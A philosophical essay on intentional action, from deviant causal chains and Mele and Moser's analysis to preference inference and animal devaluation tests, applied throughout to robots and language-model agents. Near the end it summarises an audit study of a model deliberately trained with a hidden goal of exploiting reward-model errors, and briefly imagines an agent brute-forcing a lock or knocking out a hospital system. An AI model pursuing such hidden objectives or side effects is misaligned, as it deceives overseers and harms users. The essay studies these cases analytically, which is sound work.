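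Davidson concluded that an intentional action is one that reasons cause "in the right way", and that nobody could say what the right way is without using the idea of intention again. He didn't take this to show that reasons aren't causes. Keil defends Davidson's pessimism in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*. Mele was more hopeful and thought the test case showed only that more work was needed.

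### Starting, sustaining and guiding

Like Bratman, many philosophers who have tried to solve the problem give intentions a larger role than Davidson originally did. As the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, someone can want clean teeth and know that this takes a trip to the dentist, yet not go until they intend to. Mele describes intentions as executive states. To intend something is to be settled on carrying out a plan, and the intention then starts the action, keeps it going and guides it. Suppose a woman carries a hot dish to the table. Her intention gets her to pick it up, keeps her from putting it down when it starts to burn her fingers, and guides her around a dog in her way.

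Mele (1992), in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, draws lessons from the philosopher Gregory Kavka's puzzle, which helps to show what being settled on a plan involves. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, they intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make them ill for a day. They get the money for having the intention, whether or not they drink. They have an excellent reason to want the intention, but they know that by tomorrow afternoon they will have no reason to drink, so it is hard to see how they could form it. It seems, then, that people can't form an intention just because having it would benefit them. Similarly, a language model rewarded in training for writing good plans might learn to write them without becoming any more likely to carry them out.

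The climber doesn't guide his hands. His desire makes them open, but it doesn't control how they open. If the rope had been sticky, he wouldn't have pulled his fingers away harder, as someone letting go on purpose would. If he had noticed that a safety latch still fastened the rope to his hips, he wouldn't have done anything about it.

Harry Frankfurt went further and argued that a movement is an action because of the agent's guidance, not because of the movement's history. Di Nucci, in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, discusses Frankfurt's example of a driver whose car is coasting downhill. The driver is happy with its speed and direction and never touches the controls. The car is still moving under the driver's guidance, because the driver is ready and able to step in. Frankfurt contrasts this with movements that some mechanism in the body adjusts on its own.

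Di Nucci accepts that guidance depends on causal mechanisms and that intentions may be among the causes. But he rejects defining action by its causes when these have to be mental states with just the right content. Mele holds that control requires such states. Frankfurt's approach is attractive for machines because one can observe corrections without first finding an intention in the network. However, Frankfurt distinguishes the agent from its mechanisms, and if a policy makes all the corrections, it is unclear what the machine's own guidance would be.

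### Mele and Moser's conditions

Mele and Moser's analysis combines a plan with skill and limits on luck. In simplified form, a person does something intentionally if and only if she meets four conditions:

1. She does it, and her doing it is an action.
2. In doing it she follows a plan that is part of an intention of hers, and the plan guides her.
3. Either it comes about in much the way that her evidence made likely, or she succeeds through a reliable skill.
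4. Her method is a reliable way of succeeding in the circumstances, and its reliability depends in the right way on her having reliable control over whether she succeeds.

The man at the reactor acts, and he has a rough plan, which is to type ten digits in the hope that they are the right code. He knows how the right code would stop the explosion, but his evidence makes it overwhelmingly likely that he is typing a wrong one. He can't appeal to skill instead, because nobody is skilled at guessing ten-digit codes.

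He fails the last condition most clearly, but only because it ends by requiring control. One could describe his method as typing those particular digits, which was certain to work because they were the right ones, or as typing whatever came into his head, which works once in ten billion tries. The control requirement excludes the first description, because he had no control over whether the digits he typed were the right ones. It seems to exclude Fred too. Filling in "b" was sure to give the right answer, but not because of any control Fred had.

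The third condition allows for people who have skill but bad evidence. Quillien reports a case that Mele and Fiery Cushman put to participants in 2007. Earl is an excellent bowler who believes the pins are made of stone and that he has almost no chance of knocking them down. The pins are in fact ordinary wooden ones, and he knocks them down easily. Most participants said he did so intentionally.

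Di Nucci objects that adding a plan only invites new counterexamples. Suppose the gunman planned to kill his enemy by shooting him in the chest. That plan excludes the pigs, but the bullet might hit a bulletproof vest and knock the enemy onto a knife. Anyone who adds further details to the plan to exclude the knife will soon be ascribing to people plans that nobody has.

Even a perfect match between plan and outcome isn't enough. Di Nucci imagines that Ian fires at Jen and the shot goes wide, but an invisible superhero takes hold of the bullet and guides it exactly where Ian was aiming. Everything goes as Ian planned, but he didn't control the shot. (Mele has a stranger case, in which Martians move a man's whole body.)

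These objections work well against the plan condition alone. They do less damage to the whole analysis, because it also requires control, and Ian had no reliable control over whether he hit Jen. Di Nucci replies that if control is a separate requirement, the causal theory is false, because the right mental causes are no longer enough to make an action intentional. That is true if the theory is that an action's causes alone make it intentional. But someone who thinks control consists in the intention continuing to guide the action can accept the control requirement and still hold a causal theory.

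The vagueness of the analysis seems a more serious problem. In Mele and Moser's full wording, "suitably" occurs five times and "appropriately" once. Davidson could have said that these words serve the same purpose as his "in the right way".

### How much luck people allow

The philosopher Ronald Butler posed a puzzle about luck in 1977, using two acts that each have a one in six chance of success. If Brown hopes to roll a six and does, nobody says that he rolled it intentionally. If he puts one bullet in a six-chambered revolver, spins the cylinder, fires at Smith and kills him, people say that he killed Smith intentionally.

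Nadelhoffer (2004), in *The Butler problem revisited*, put versions of the puzzle to undergraduates, 40 for each question:

| What Brown did | Did he intentionally… | Yes |
|---|---|---|
| Shot Smith after spinning the chamber | kill Smith? | 92.5% |
| Shot at a paper target after spinning the chamber | hit the bull's-eye? | 75% |
| Rolled a six and won a game | roll a six? | 10% |
| Rolled a six and won a game | win the game? | 62.5% |
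| Rolled a six, which set off a bomb and killed Smith | roll a six? | 55% |
| Rolled a six, which set off a bomb and killed Smith | kill Smith? | 87.5% |

Brown has no more control over the die when it sets off a bomb than when it wins a game, but many more people say he rolled the six intentionally in the bomb case. Nadelhoffer takes this as evidence against any analysis that makes skill necessary for intentional action. Mele had suggested that people wrongly assume nobody can be to blame for something they didn't do intentionally. To test this, Nadelhoffer first asked another group about a drunk driver who killed a family. They blamed the driver heavily, yet 92% said he hadn't killed the family intentionally, so they evidently didn't hold this assumption. When they then read about the bomb, 47.5% still said Brown rolled the six intentionally.

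The answers also depend on whether the question is about a means or an end. Brown only had to roll a six to win the game, yet far more people said that he won intentionally than that he rolled the six intentionally. Quillien discusses a similar case in which Joan wants to kill Bill and pulls a lever that opens one of ten boxes at random. The lever opens box eight, the only one that contains poison. People tend to say that Joan intentionally killed Bill but not that she intentionally opened box eight.

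According to Quillien's explanation, people call a result intentional when they see a strong causal link between the agent's desire for it and the result. Bill would have lived if Joan hadn't wanted him dead, because she wouldn't have pulled the lever. But if she had wanted to open box three, she would still have pulled it, and box eight could still have opened. People also consider how easily the attempt could have failed, which would explain why they don't say a novice who hits a target by luck did so intentionally.

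This helps to explain the answers about the reactor. The explosion would have happened if the man hadn't wanted to stop it, and stopping it was his goal. The same people might well deny that he intentionally typed the correct code. But his attempt was almost certain to fail, and Quillien admits that current models of causal judgement have trouble with the case.

These experiments show that people use "intentionally" more loosely than Mele and Moser's analysis allows. But anyone who wants to know which results a person or a machine can repeat still has good reason to distinguish the guesser from the engineer.

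### Two targets

In 1984, Bratman argued against the Simple View, which holds that doing something intentionally requires intending to do exactly that. In his example, an ambidextrous player plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each. Hitting either target ends both games. If the player is about to hit both at the same moment, both games shut down and neither hit counts. The player knows this, but each target is so hard to hit that it makes sense to go for both.

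Suppose the player hits the left-hand target through skill, in the way she was trying to. She seems to have hit it intentionally, so on the Simple View she intended to hit it. But her attitude to the right-hand target was the same, so she must have intended to hit that one too. She would then have had two intentions that she knew couldn't both succeed, which Bratman considers irrational. Since she wasn't irrational to play as she did, he concludes that she didn't intend to hit either target in particular. She hit the left-hand one intentionally because she was aiming at it while carrying out some other intention, such as to hit one of the two.

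Hugh McCann defended the Simple View by accepting that the player has both intentions. He argued that if it can be reasonable to try for two things that exclude each other, it can be reasonable to intend both. Few philosophers have agreed with him. Mele and Moser's analysis doesn't settle the issue, because it requires a plan that is part of some intention, but not necessarily an intention to do the action itself.

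A language model agent could easily be in the player's position. Suppose it sends two different repairs to a system that accepts only the first one to pass its tests. If the second repair passes first, the agent may have installed it intentionally, even though it wrote in its plan only that one of the two should be installed. Someone who searched the plan for an intention to install that particular repair would not find one, and would wrongly conclude that the agent installed it unintentionally.

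### The dog and the chairman

Unlike Bratman's player, who was at least trying to hit the target she hit, the woman who wakes the dog by turning on the light isn't trying to wake it. Mele holds that some actions are neither intentional nor unintentional, and waking the dog fits this third class well. She doesn't wake the dog intentionally, because waking it is not part of her plan. But "unintentionally" is also wrong, because it suggests that she did it by accident or without knowing. Some formal tests of a machine's intentions are designed to exclude side effects.

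Joshua Knobe found in 2003 that people are more likely to call a side effect intentional when it is harmful than when it is helpful. He gave people in a New York park a story about a company chairman who hears that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman says that he doesn't care about the environment and only wants to make as much money as possible. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. Of those who read this version, 82% said that the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. Others read the same story with "help" in place of "harm", and only 23% of them said that he had helped the environment intentionally.

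The chairman had the same aim and the same indifference in both stories. Knobe concluded that moral judgement affects whether people call a side effect intentional. Quillien's causal theory suggests another explanation. In its full form, the theory concerns the agent's attitude towards a result, which can be indifference as well as desire. A chairman who cared about the environment might have cancelled the harmful programme, so the chairman's indifference helped to cause the harm. His indifference contributed much less to the benefit, because a chairman who cared would also have gone ahead with the helpful programme.

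Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer asked related questions about AI in *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021). Their 513 participants each read about a human, a group or an AI-controlled robot that knowingly risked causing serious harm. Participants ascribed fairly similar states of mind to all three and blamed them to a similar degree. They could say that the robot "knew" about the risk only in a manner of speaking, but they mostly didn't. The study concerned recklessness and the wish to do harm, so it doesn't show whether Knobe's gap would appear with an AI chairman. It does suggest that people will readily judge a machine's state of mind from a short story, without being told how the machine works.

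Such judgements are a poor guide to whether an agent meant to cause a side effect. If a language model agent shuts down a hospital's booking system while installing an update, people will probably be more inclined to call the side effect intentional than if the update had sped the system up. But the seriousness of the harm is not evidence of what the agent planned. The agent might have planned the shutdown as a necessary step, foreseen it and gone ahead anyway, or not considered it at all.

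### Practice and luck in a trained policy

Deviant chains can occur in machines too. Suppose an agent plans to stop a server and starts writing a long justification to a log file. The file fills the disk, and the server crashes before the agent issues any command. The plan caused the server to stop, as the climber's thought caused his grip to loosen, but it didn't guide what happened. Because the result matches the plan, someone would have to trace the steps between the plan and the crash to discover this.

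The cleaning robot in the corridor, by contrast, reaches the dock reliably. If somebody pushes it back a square, it goes right again, correcting its course in something like the way Frankfurt describes. But nothing in its two-line policy represents the dock or a plan for getting there, so on Mele and Moser's analysis it fails the plan condition, however good its control is. A policy that predicts where each move will lead and chooses its moves accordingly is a better candidate for intentional action. So is a language model agent, provided that its plan steers its commands.

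How a policy acquired its skill seems to matter less than whether it can now adjust to what happens. A pianist whose teacher chose every exercise still plays the right notes intentionally. Similarly, a policy's skill need not belong to the developers who trained it.

Early in training, a policy tries many moves at random, and its first success may be as lucky as the man's code. Training then makes the successful moves more likely, so its hundredth success is not luck. Similarly, if the man at the reactor wrote down his ten digits and used them again the next day, he would shut the reactor down intentionally.

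A policy may still have learned only a narrow skill. Imagine a robot arm that practised picking up a cup that always stood in the same place. It succeeds every time in the laboratory but misses once someone moves the cup ten centimetres. It has a reliable routine for one situation but very little control over whether it picks up cups. An arm that finds the cup wherever it stands has much more control. A high success rate is therefore weak evidence of control unless the tests vary the situation, preferably in ways that training didn't.

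Luck also depends on whether one considers a single attempt or the whole method. A program that could try a million codes a second would get through all ten billion in under three hours. The try that worked would have been no more likely to be right than the man's guess, but the method couldn't fail. If an agent wrote and ran such a program to get past a lock, it would be wrong to say that the agent opened the lock by luck.

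Suppose each run of an agent has one chance in a thousand of solving a problem, and a developer starts 5,000 independent runs. The chance that at least one will succeed is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99%. The run that finds the answer is lucky, but the developer's method is reliable, so the developer may have solved the problem intentionally even if the run did not.

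## The man moved from outside: whether behaviour alone can settle intention

Norm's hat is on the roof, and he is about to climb a ladder to fetch it. Unknown to him, Martians have read his mind. They paralyse his body and use electrical jolts to the muscles to move it up the ladder just as he intended. If they detect any sign that he is about to change his mind, they return control to him at once. Norm thinks he is climbing the ladder, and so does a neighbour who is watching.

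Alfred Mele published this case in 2000, and a review of *Free Will and Action Explanation* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews retells it. Norm doesn't seem to be climbing at all, because the Martians are doing it for him. But the neighbour couldn't discover this by changing the situation. If the hat blew down onto the lawn, Norm would change his mind, the Martians would let go, and he would climb down. Norm therefore passes tests of this kind, which Davidson's climber, whose hands slipped, would have failed.

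### Purposes without causes

Mele aimed the case at philosophers who think that purposes explain actions without causing them. Davidson had challenged his opponents to say what, if not causation, distinguishes the reason someone acted on from reasons they merely had. George Wilson answered that the person acted "for the purpose of" the one and not the others. Speaks (2004), in *Wilson's teleological alternative to causalism*, suggests how this could work. On Davidson's theory, the woman at the light switch has a general belief that flipping switches lets her see. On Wilson's, she also intends this particular movement of her hand to let her see the stairs. Because that intention is already about the movement, no causal link is needed to connect the two. The drawback is that such an intention can't be broken down into simpler states such as beliefs and desires.

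According to Scott Sehon, we find out what someone's purpose was by looking for a goal that the behaviour suits and that the agent has some reason to value, and by asking what the agent would have done if things had been different. Löhrer (2006), in *Abweichende Kausalketten, abwegige Handlungsverläufe und die Rückkehr teleologischer Handlungserklärungen*, gives the example of someone who goes to a café and wants both to meet friends there and to get out of the office. If the purpose was to get out of the office, a walk would have done just as well, but if it was to meet the friends, the person would have stayed at work on hearing that they weren't coming. For Sehon, facts about purpose make these "would have" statements true, and those facts don't rest on anything causal.

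Mele replies that all such statements could favour the friends while somebody was manipulating the person's behaviour. Löhrer suspects that this reply only repeats the demand for a cause. But in Norm's case we know what makes the statements true. The Martians are watching his mind, so he would come down if the hat blew away, and their watching is hardly a fact about what Norm is doing.

Tests of this kind can also mislead when nobody is interfering. Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, discusses Megan Fritts's example of a shopper who goes to an egg stall because of a crush on the farmer. The shopper also plans to make omelettes and sincerely believes that the omelettes are the reason for going. If the farmer were away, the shopper would still buy eggs for the omelettes. Someone who tested whether the shopper came on such a day would wrongly conclude that the crush played no part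 in the original visit.

Capraru thinks Wilson and Sehon have met Davidson's challenge but face a different one. People often do what they have reason to do, which would be a huge coincidence if their reasons had no influence on their behaviour. Sehon allows that each action has a causal story, but thinks these stories have nothing in common that physical science could describe. Capraru answers that physics will probably never describe natural selection in general terms either, but biologists don't conclude that adaptations lack a causal history. This seems a good answer, and it suits machines well, since two networks could pursue the same goal through quite different arithmetic and the goal could still be a cause in each.

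### Sehon's answer

Sehon accepts the seemingly absurd consequence that Norm does climb the ladder. He argues that if Norm had been about to squeeze a trigger and kill somebody, we would hold him fully responsible, which suggests that squeezing it would have been his action. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that the argument can be reversed, since anyone who doubts that Norm squeezed the trigger will also doubt that he is responsible for it.

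Sehon also compares Norm with Jane, who has a paralysed finger. Doctors install one device that detects when she is about to move it and another that moves it as she planned. Sehon argues that Jane moves her finger and that Norm likewise climbs the ladder. The reviewer denies that people move their own bodies in such cases, but Jane's devices do seem to be her tools, like an artificial hand. They have no plans of their own, whereas the Martians choose to go along with Norm's plan and could choose to stop. So one can agree with Sehon about Jane and still disagree about Norm.

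In another version, the Martians start moving Norm before he has given the hat a thought. Sehon agrees that Norm isn't acting in this case, because he would be baffled to find himself on a ladder. The reviewer replies that people are sometimes surprised by their own actions. He once looked up from thinking about Sehon's book to find that the smell of cookies had drawn him to the kitchen. If Norm instead wants both to climb the ladder and to clean the garage, and hasn't decided between them when the Martians start, his climbing fits something he wants, so on Sehon's view he apparently acts. But it is hard to see how a desire that does nothing to move him could make the difference between acting and not acting.

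Barry (2009), in *Intentional Action, Deviance, and Causation*, argues that non-causal accounts of intentional action have their own deviant cases. Andy, a terrible basketball player, throws the ball wildly and intends that very throw to go in. An onlooker falls over laughing and hits a switch that starts a fan, and the fan blows the ball into the hoop. Andy has an intention about the right movement, as Wilson requires, but he doesn't score intentionally.

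Something like Norm's situation could easily arise with a robot. Suppose a robot arm's program plans to pour a cup of tea, but a hidden operator reads the plan and moves the arm by remote control to pour the tea. A video of the arm would look the same with or without the operator. Anyone who learned about the operator would stop saying that the program had poured the tea.

### Block's lookup table

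In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that raises a similar doubt about thinking. A team of programmers writes down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour of typing. When someone types a line, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints its next line. The machine would talk as sensibly as a person, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking behind its answers.

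Nobody could build the machine. Even with an average of only two sensible choices for each character, a 1,000-character conversation could go in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways, or about 10³⁰¹, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. But Block's argument doesn't depend on the machine being practical, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is.

The cleaning robot's two-line policy, however, is a small table that does everything a robot with a map and a plan would do in that corridor. Behaviour in such a small world therefore can't reveal which kind of robot it is.

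### A sign of intention, or all there is to it

People who say that behaviour "shows" intention may be making either an evidential or a constitutive claim. The evidential claim is that behaviour is a sign of intention, as smoke is a sign of fire. The constitutive claim is that intention consists only in the right pattern of behaviour, so anything with that pattern has the intention.

Norm and the lookup table barely weaken the evidential claim. People on ladders are hardly ever under Martian control, so the neighbour was reasonable to think that Norm was climbing, and was just unlucky to be wrong. The constitutive claim, however, must hold even in far-fetched cases. Norm does intend to fetch his hat, so his case counts against the idea that someone acts intentionally whenever their movements match their intention. Block's machine is a more extreme case, because its answers seem to have no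 thoughts behind them.

Interpretationists, who broadly follow Dennett in tying belief and desire to successful interpretation, have an answer to each case. In Norm's case, they can say that the neighbour saw too little. Someone who could also see the Martians would notice that Norm's body stops when they get bored, and that treating the Martians as the agents gives better predictions. On this reply, behaviour still settles the question of intention, provided the observer considers all of it.

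Interpretationists can also reply to Block that a pattern is real enough if it supports prediction, as Dennett held about the stockbroker placing an order. Block's full lookup table can't exist, so any actual machine that converses well for an hour has to produce its answers from something far smaller. To do that, it must use regularities in the world and the conversation, and an interpretationist can say that this is a large part of thinking.

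This is a good reason to be impressed by a machine that behaves sensibly across a huge range of situations, but it supports the evidential claim more than the constitutive one. It treats behaviour as evidence that there is no table inside, which would be irrelevant if what was inside made no difference. Wong similarly objects that we would stop calling a system an agent if we discovered that nothing in its construction could plausibly support agency, however strict the behavioural tests it had passed.

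### Three readings of the same robot

Even a complete record of behaviour is consistent with more than one goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagine an observer who knows a person's whole policy π and so can predict every choice. The observer wants to split the policy into a reward function R, which gives each action in each situation a value, and a "planner" p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The two must satisfy p(R) = π.

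For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects them. The cleaning robot's policy, for example, fits all of these:

| Reading | Value of going right | Value of going left | Rule for choosing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent, wants to go right | 1 | 0 | Take the highest value | Right |
| Incompetent, wants not to go right | −1 | 0 | Take the lowest value | Right |
| Reflex with no goal | 0 | 0 | Go right whatever the values are | Right |

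Watching the robot for longer won't help, because all three make the same choice in both squares.

It is tempting to say that the simplest reading must be the right one, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given description. Suppose someone has found the true goal and planner. A short extra program can work out the policy from them and turn it into a reflex, "do this, whatever the goal". The reflex reading is therefore never much longer than the shortest reading of all. Reversing both the goal and the planner takes little more than two minus signs, so simplicity can't rule out the incompetent robot either. (The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the true reading had a very short name.)

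Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that, for human beings, the sensible reading is longer than the reflex because it would have to describe people's biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include how much stronger it was, and why.

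The reading of the robot as incompetent may be less of a rival than it looks, because always picking the worst action takes exactly as much skill as always picking the best. An interpretationist could say that the two readings describe the same robot in different terms, and that no further fact makes one of them right. Reflex is a more serious rival explanation, because a robot that compares possible actions could differ internally from one that follows a fixed rule.

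### Narrowing the choice

In Sehon's everyday example of the same problem, Paul connects a new car battery in a way that burns through the cables. If we always interpreted people as choosing the best means to their ends, we would have to conclude that Paul was an expert who wanted to ruin his battery. Sehon therefore adds a principle of simplicity, by which we should avoid complicating our picture of everything else Paul does. In the rest of his life he wants his car to start, so he probably made a mistake.

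Sehon's appeal to simplicity works only because he also assumes that people are mostly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that an assumption of this kind is necessary, and call it "normative" because it can't be learned from observation alone. People must share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want.

A common assumption in machine learning is that people choose better actions more often but sometimes slip. The probability of an action is then proportional to e^(βv), where v is the action's value and β is how reliable the person is. If going right is worth 1, going left is worth 0 and β is 2, the person goes right about 88% of the time. If the values are reversed, the figure drops to 12%, so a few observations are enough to tell the two goals apart. But the method fails when people keep making the same mistake, such as mislaying their keys every morning,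 because the mistake then looks like something they want.

We have better reason to assume competence in a trained policy, because its developers know what they rewarded and can check that the score went up. The cleaning robot is therefore unlikely to be trying to avoid the dock and failing, though it may still just be going right.

Moving the dock would reveal that, but it can't rule out a longer reflex with a separate instruction for each dock position. As the tests become more varied, though, that list of instructions has to grow, while the explanation "it is trying to reach the dock" stays the same length.

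In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg turned this kind of comparison into a calculation. They describe a "device" directly by which inputs lead to which outputs, and an "agent" by what it is trying to maximise. They then use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given evidence, to work out which description is more likely given the behaviour. They tested this on the paths of an object in a simple grid world.

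Suppose someone puts the dock at a random end of a corridor ten times, and the robot goes towards it every time. If an agent would go the wrong way 5% of the time, the probability of ten successes is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.6. For a device that ignores the dock, it is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. The evidence therefore favours the agent over this device by roughly 600 to 1. But a device with the rule "move towards anything dock-shaped", which wasn't included in the comparison, would also have succeeded every time. The conclusion depends on which devices one includes and how likely one thought each was beforehand.

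### Looking inside

Wong wants evidence of both behaviour and construction, and compares people who study behaviour to field biologists meeting a new species and people who study construction to physiologists.

In Norm's case, a physiologist would have detected what the neighbour missed. According to Löhrer, Mele imagines creatures in which an intention leads the motor cortex to send specific instructions to the muscles. Without those signals, the creatures aren't acting. Sehon objects that a pianist playing a very fast run can't be controlling each finger in this way, yet still plays it intentionally. The objection would not apply to a looser requirement that the plan make a difference to what happens, other than through someone else's decision to go along with it.

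Researchers can test for this in a network by finding something that looks like a plan, changing it and seeing whether the behaviour changes too. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Thomas Bush and colleagues did this with a network trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Nobody had programmed the network to plan. From its internal activity, the researchers could predict which way it would later push the boxes and from which squares. When they altered this activity to represent a different route, the network tended to take that route. The network also played better when it had extra time to compute before moving, as one would expect of a planner but not of a simple reflex.

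*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Jack Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reports planning on a smaller scale in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers gave the model a line of verse ending in "grab it" and asked for a second line that rhymed. Before the model wrote any of the second line, activity representing the word "rabbit" appeared inside it, and the finished line ended in that word. When the researchers suppressed this activity, the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". When they put in "green" instead, it wrote a line that led up to "green". The model was therefore choosing earlier words to suit a later one, which is a small example of fitting means to an end.

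These experiments are evidence against a simple reflex, and they also show that the plans help cause the behaviour, unlike Norm's. But both plans were short and concerned a single puzzle or a single line. It is harder to find a goal that a model pursues across many different tasks.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether investigators could find a goal that had been deliberately trained into a model. The goal was to do whatever the model believed the programs that score language models would wrongly reward, such as adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. Four teams tried to work out what was odd about the model. The three that could examine its internal activity and training data found the hidden goal. The fourth could only talk to the model, and failed. This comparison doesn't show how much the internal evidence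 helped, because the training data alone revealed a good deal. Some of the internal evidence was still striking, because some of the activity that appeared when the model read about the scoring programs' mistakes also appeared when it exploited them.

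## The rat and the lever: behavioural tests for intention in animals

A hungry rat gets a food pellet when it presses a lever, and after a few sessions it presses steadily. It may want the pellet and know that pressing produces it. Or each pellet may have strengthened a link between the sight of the lever and the movement of pressing, so that the rat now presses whenever it sees the lever, whether or not it wants the food. Both explanations predict the same behaviour, so watching the rat for longer won't show which is correct.

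Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, tested the two explanations by giving rats an aversion to one of two foods. The rats earned one kind of pellet by pressing a lever and got another kind free, whatever they did. The two foods came on separate days in the first experiment and alternated within each session in the second. The researchers then took the lever away and paired one of the foods with illness until the rats wouldn't eat it. For the experimental group this was the food they had earned, and for the control group it was the free food. When the rats got the lever back, pressing it no longer produced anything. In both experiments, the experimental group pressed less than the control group.

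Both groups had been ill and both had learned to dislike a food, so feeling sick can't explain the difference. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. It was also important that the final test delivered no food, because a disgusting pellet after each press would have discouraged even a rat pressing from habit. Without pellets, the rats had to combine two things they had learned at different times, that pressing produced this food and that this food was now disgusting.

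Some pressing continued despite the rats' aversion, and Dickinson later recalled that the researchers suspected it was habit.

### How practice changes the result

Adams followed this up in 1982 by varying the amount of training. According to *Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children* (Klossek, Yu and Dickinson, 2011), rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less once the food was spoiled, but rats that had made 500 pressed as much as if it had not been. Someone who tested only the second group might have concluded that rats never press a lever to get food.

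Long practice doesn't always have this effect. Rats that can choose between actions with different rewards tend to stay sensitive to a change in the food, even after a lot of training. Klossek and colleagues found something similar in 42 children aged three and four, who touched pictures of butterflies on a screen to play clips from two cartoons. Half of the children could choose between two butterflies on every turn, while the others saw only one at a time. The researchers then played the clips from one cartoon five times to make the children tired of it. In a final test without any clips, the children who had been free to choose preferred the butterfly that went with the other cartoon, while the rest showed no such preference.

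The rate of reward also matters. Hu, Fujimaki and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, gave rats two levers, one at a time, that produced different foods. One group could earn food about every 15 seconds and another about every 90 seconds. When one food was spoiled, the first group, after some 1,400 rewards, kept pressing for it as before, while the second group, after about 470, pressed less. When the researchers reversed the totals, both groups pressed less for the spoiled food. In these experiments, then, habit seems to have required rewards that were both frequent and numerous.

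Habits are harder to produce in human volunteers. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* reports three experiments in which some people had three days of extra practice at pressing a key for rewards. When pressing began to make a reward less likely, they cut back as much as people without the extra practice. Researchers may also fail to make the reward unattractive enough. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that this can make goal-directed actions look like habits, because someone who still wants the reward has good reason to carry on.

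### A belief and a desire

Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson based a general test on such experiments in their 1990 paper "The Intentionality of Animal Action". "Intentionality" here has its philosophical sense, in which a mental state is about something, but behaviour that passes their test is also a good candidate for action done with a further aim. Heyes and Dickinson wanted experimental evidence, whereas Anscombe was content to see a cat's intention in the way it stalked a bird.

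*GOALIATH*, a recent theory of goal-directed behaviour, restates the two criteria. The belief criterion requires evidence that the animal knows how its behaviour relates to the outcome, and the desire criterion requires evidence that it wants the outcome. *Folk Psychology Won’t Go Away* (Heyes and Dickinson, 1995) adds that the belief and the desire must interact rationally to produce the action.

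Adams and Dickinson tested for the desire by changing the value of the food while leaving the lever as it was. A test for the belief keeps the food the same and changes what the action does, for example with an "omission schedule", on which the action cancels food that would otherwise have come. An animal that acts because it believes the action produces food should then stop.

Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that failed this test. It had learned that a small visual signal meant food was coming, and pecked at it. The experimenters then arranged for pecking to cancel the food. At first the pigeon pecked on every trial and got nothing. Because the signal no longer predicted food, the pecking died away. Once the pigeon stopped, food followed the signal again and the pecking resumed. The pigeon went through two full cycles in 40 trials, and Heyes and Dickinson say that such cycles can often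 continue indefinitely.

Some rats pressed the lever less when the food it produced was spoiled. This is evidence of a belief as well as a desire, because they couldn't have adjusted this way without having learned which food the lever produced.

An animal can also fail these tests for reasons unrelated to habit. Suppose a rat has learned while hungry to press a lever for sugar water, and a researcher then makes it thirsty instead. The change affects how much the rat presses only if it has already tasted sugar water while thirsty. Until then, apparently, it hasn't learned what sugar water is worth to it when it is thirsty.

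In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) trained thirsty rats to press a lever and then pull a chain for sugar water, or to do so in the opposite order. After a single bout of illness, the rats performed the second action less often but the first as often as before. They cut back on the first only after tasting the sugar water again. Someone who measured only the first action could have mistaken it for a habit. The researchers suspect that the second action depends on a simpler process, in which the animal responds to signs that food is near. If so, the second action is weaker evidence of a goal than the first, even though it changed sooner.

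### Allen and Bekoff's objections

The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected that no experiment can test a belief in isolation. If a rat keeps pressing the lever, one can always say that it has the belief but that some other assumption was wrong. Heyes and Dickinson agree, and say they never thought a single experiment could be decisive. They worry more about attributing beliefs and desires too readily, because people find it easy to explain almost anything that way, including a sunflower turning towards the light. Unless someone can say when such an explanation would be wrong, there is little reason to accept it for a rat.

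In *Intentionality: Natural and Artificial*, Colin Allen argues against defining aboutness before comparing animals, people and computers. Chemists studied gold by its colour, density and hardness before they knew anything about atoms. If they had defined gold by those properties, they would have prejudged what they were trying to find out. This is a good reason not to define having a goal by the two criteria, but they can still be a useful test for it, as density was for gold.

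Allen and Bekoff also questioned the omission schedule. In an experiment by Hershberger, chicks kept running towards a food bowl although moving away would have worked better. They still reached the food about 30% of the time, and Allen and Bekoff suggested that this might be enough to maintain a belief that approaching works. Heyes and Dickinson reply that the pigeon's cycles don't fit this explanation. If the pigeon had believed that pecking produced food, food that came when it wasn't pecking should have weakened the belief. Instead, that food started it pecking again. This reply seems right about the pigeon, but it is less clear whether it also applies to the chicks.

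Their last disagreement is about whether an animal's mental states must show up in rational action. A predator might have a mental image of its prey, or a bee a mental map, that affects its behaviour in some other way. Heyes and Dickinson accept that this is possible but ask how anyone could tell. Behaviour that suits an animal's natural surroundings isn't enough evidence, because evolution may have produced a reflex that can look just like a sensible choice there without the animal reasoning about anything. To tell the two apart, one has to put the animal in a situation where the reflex gives the wrong result.

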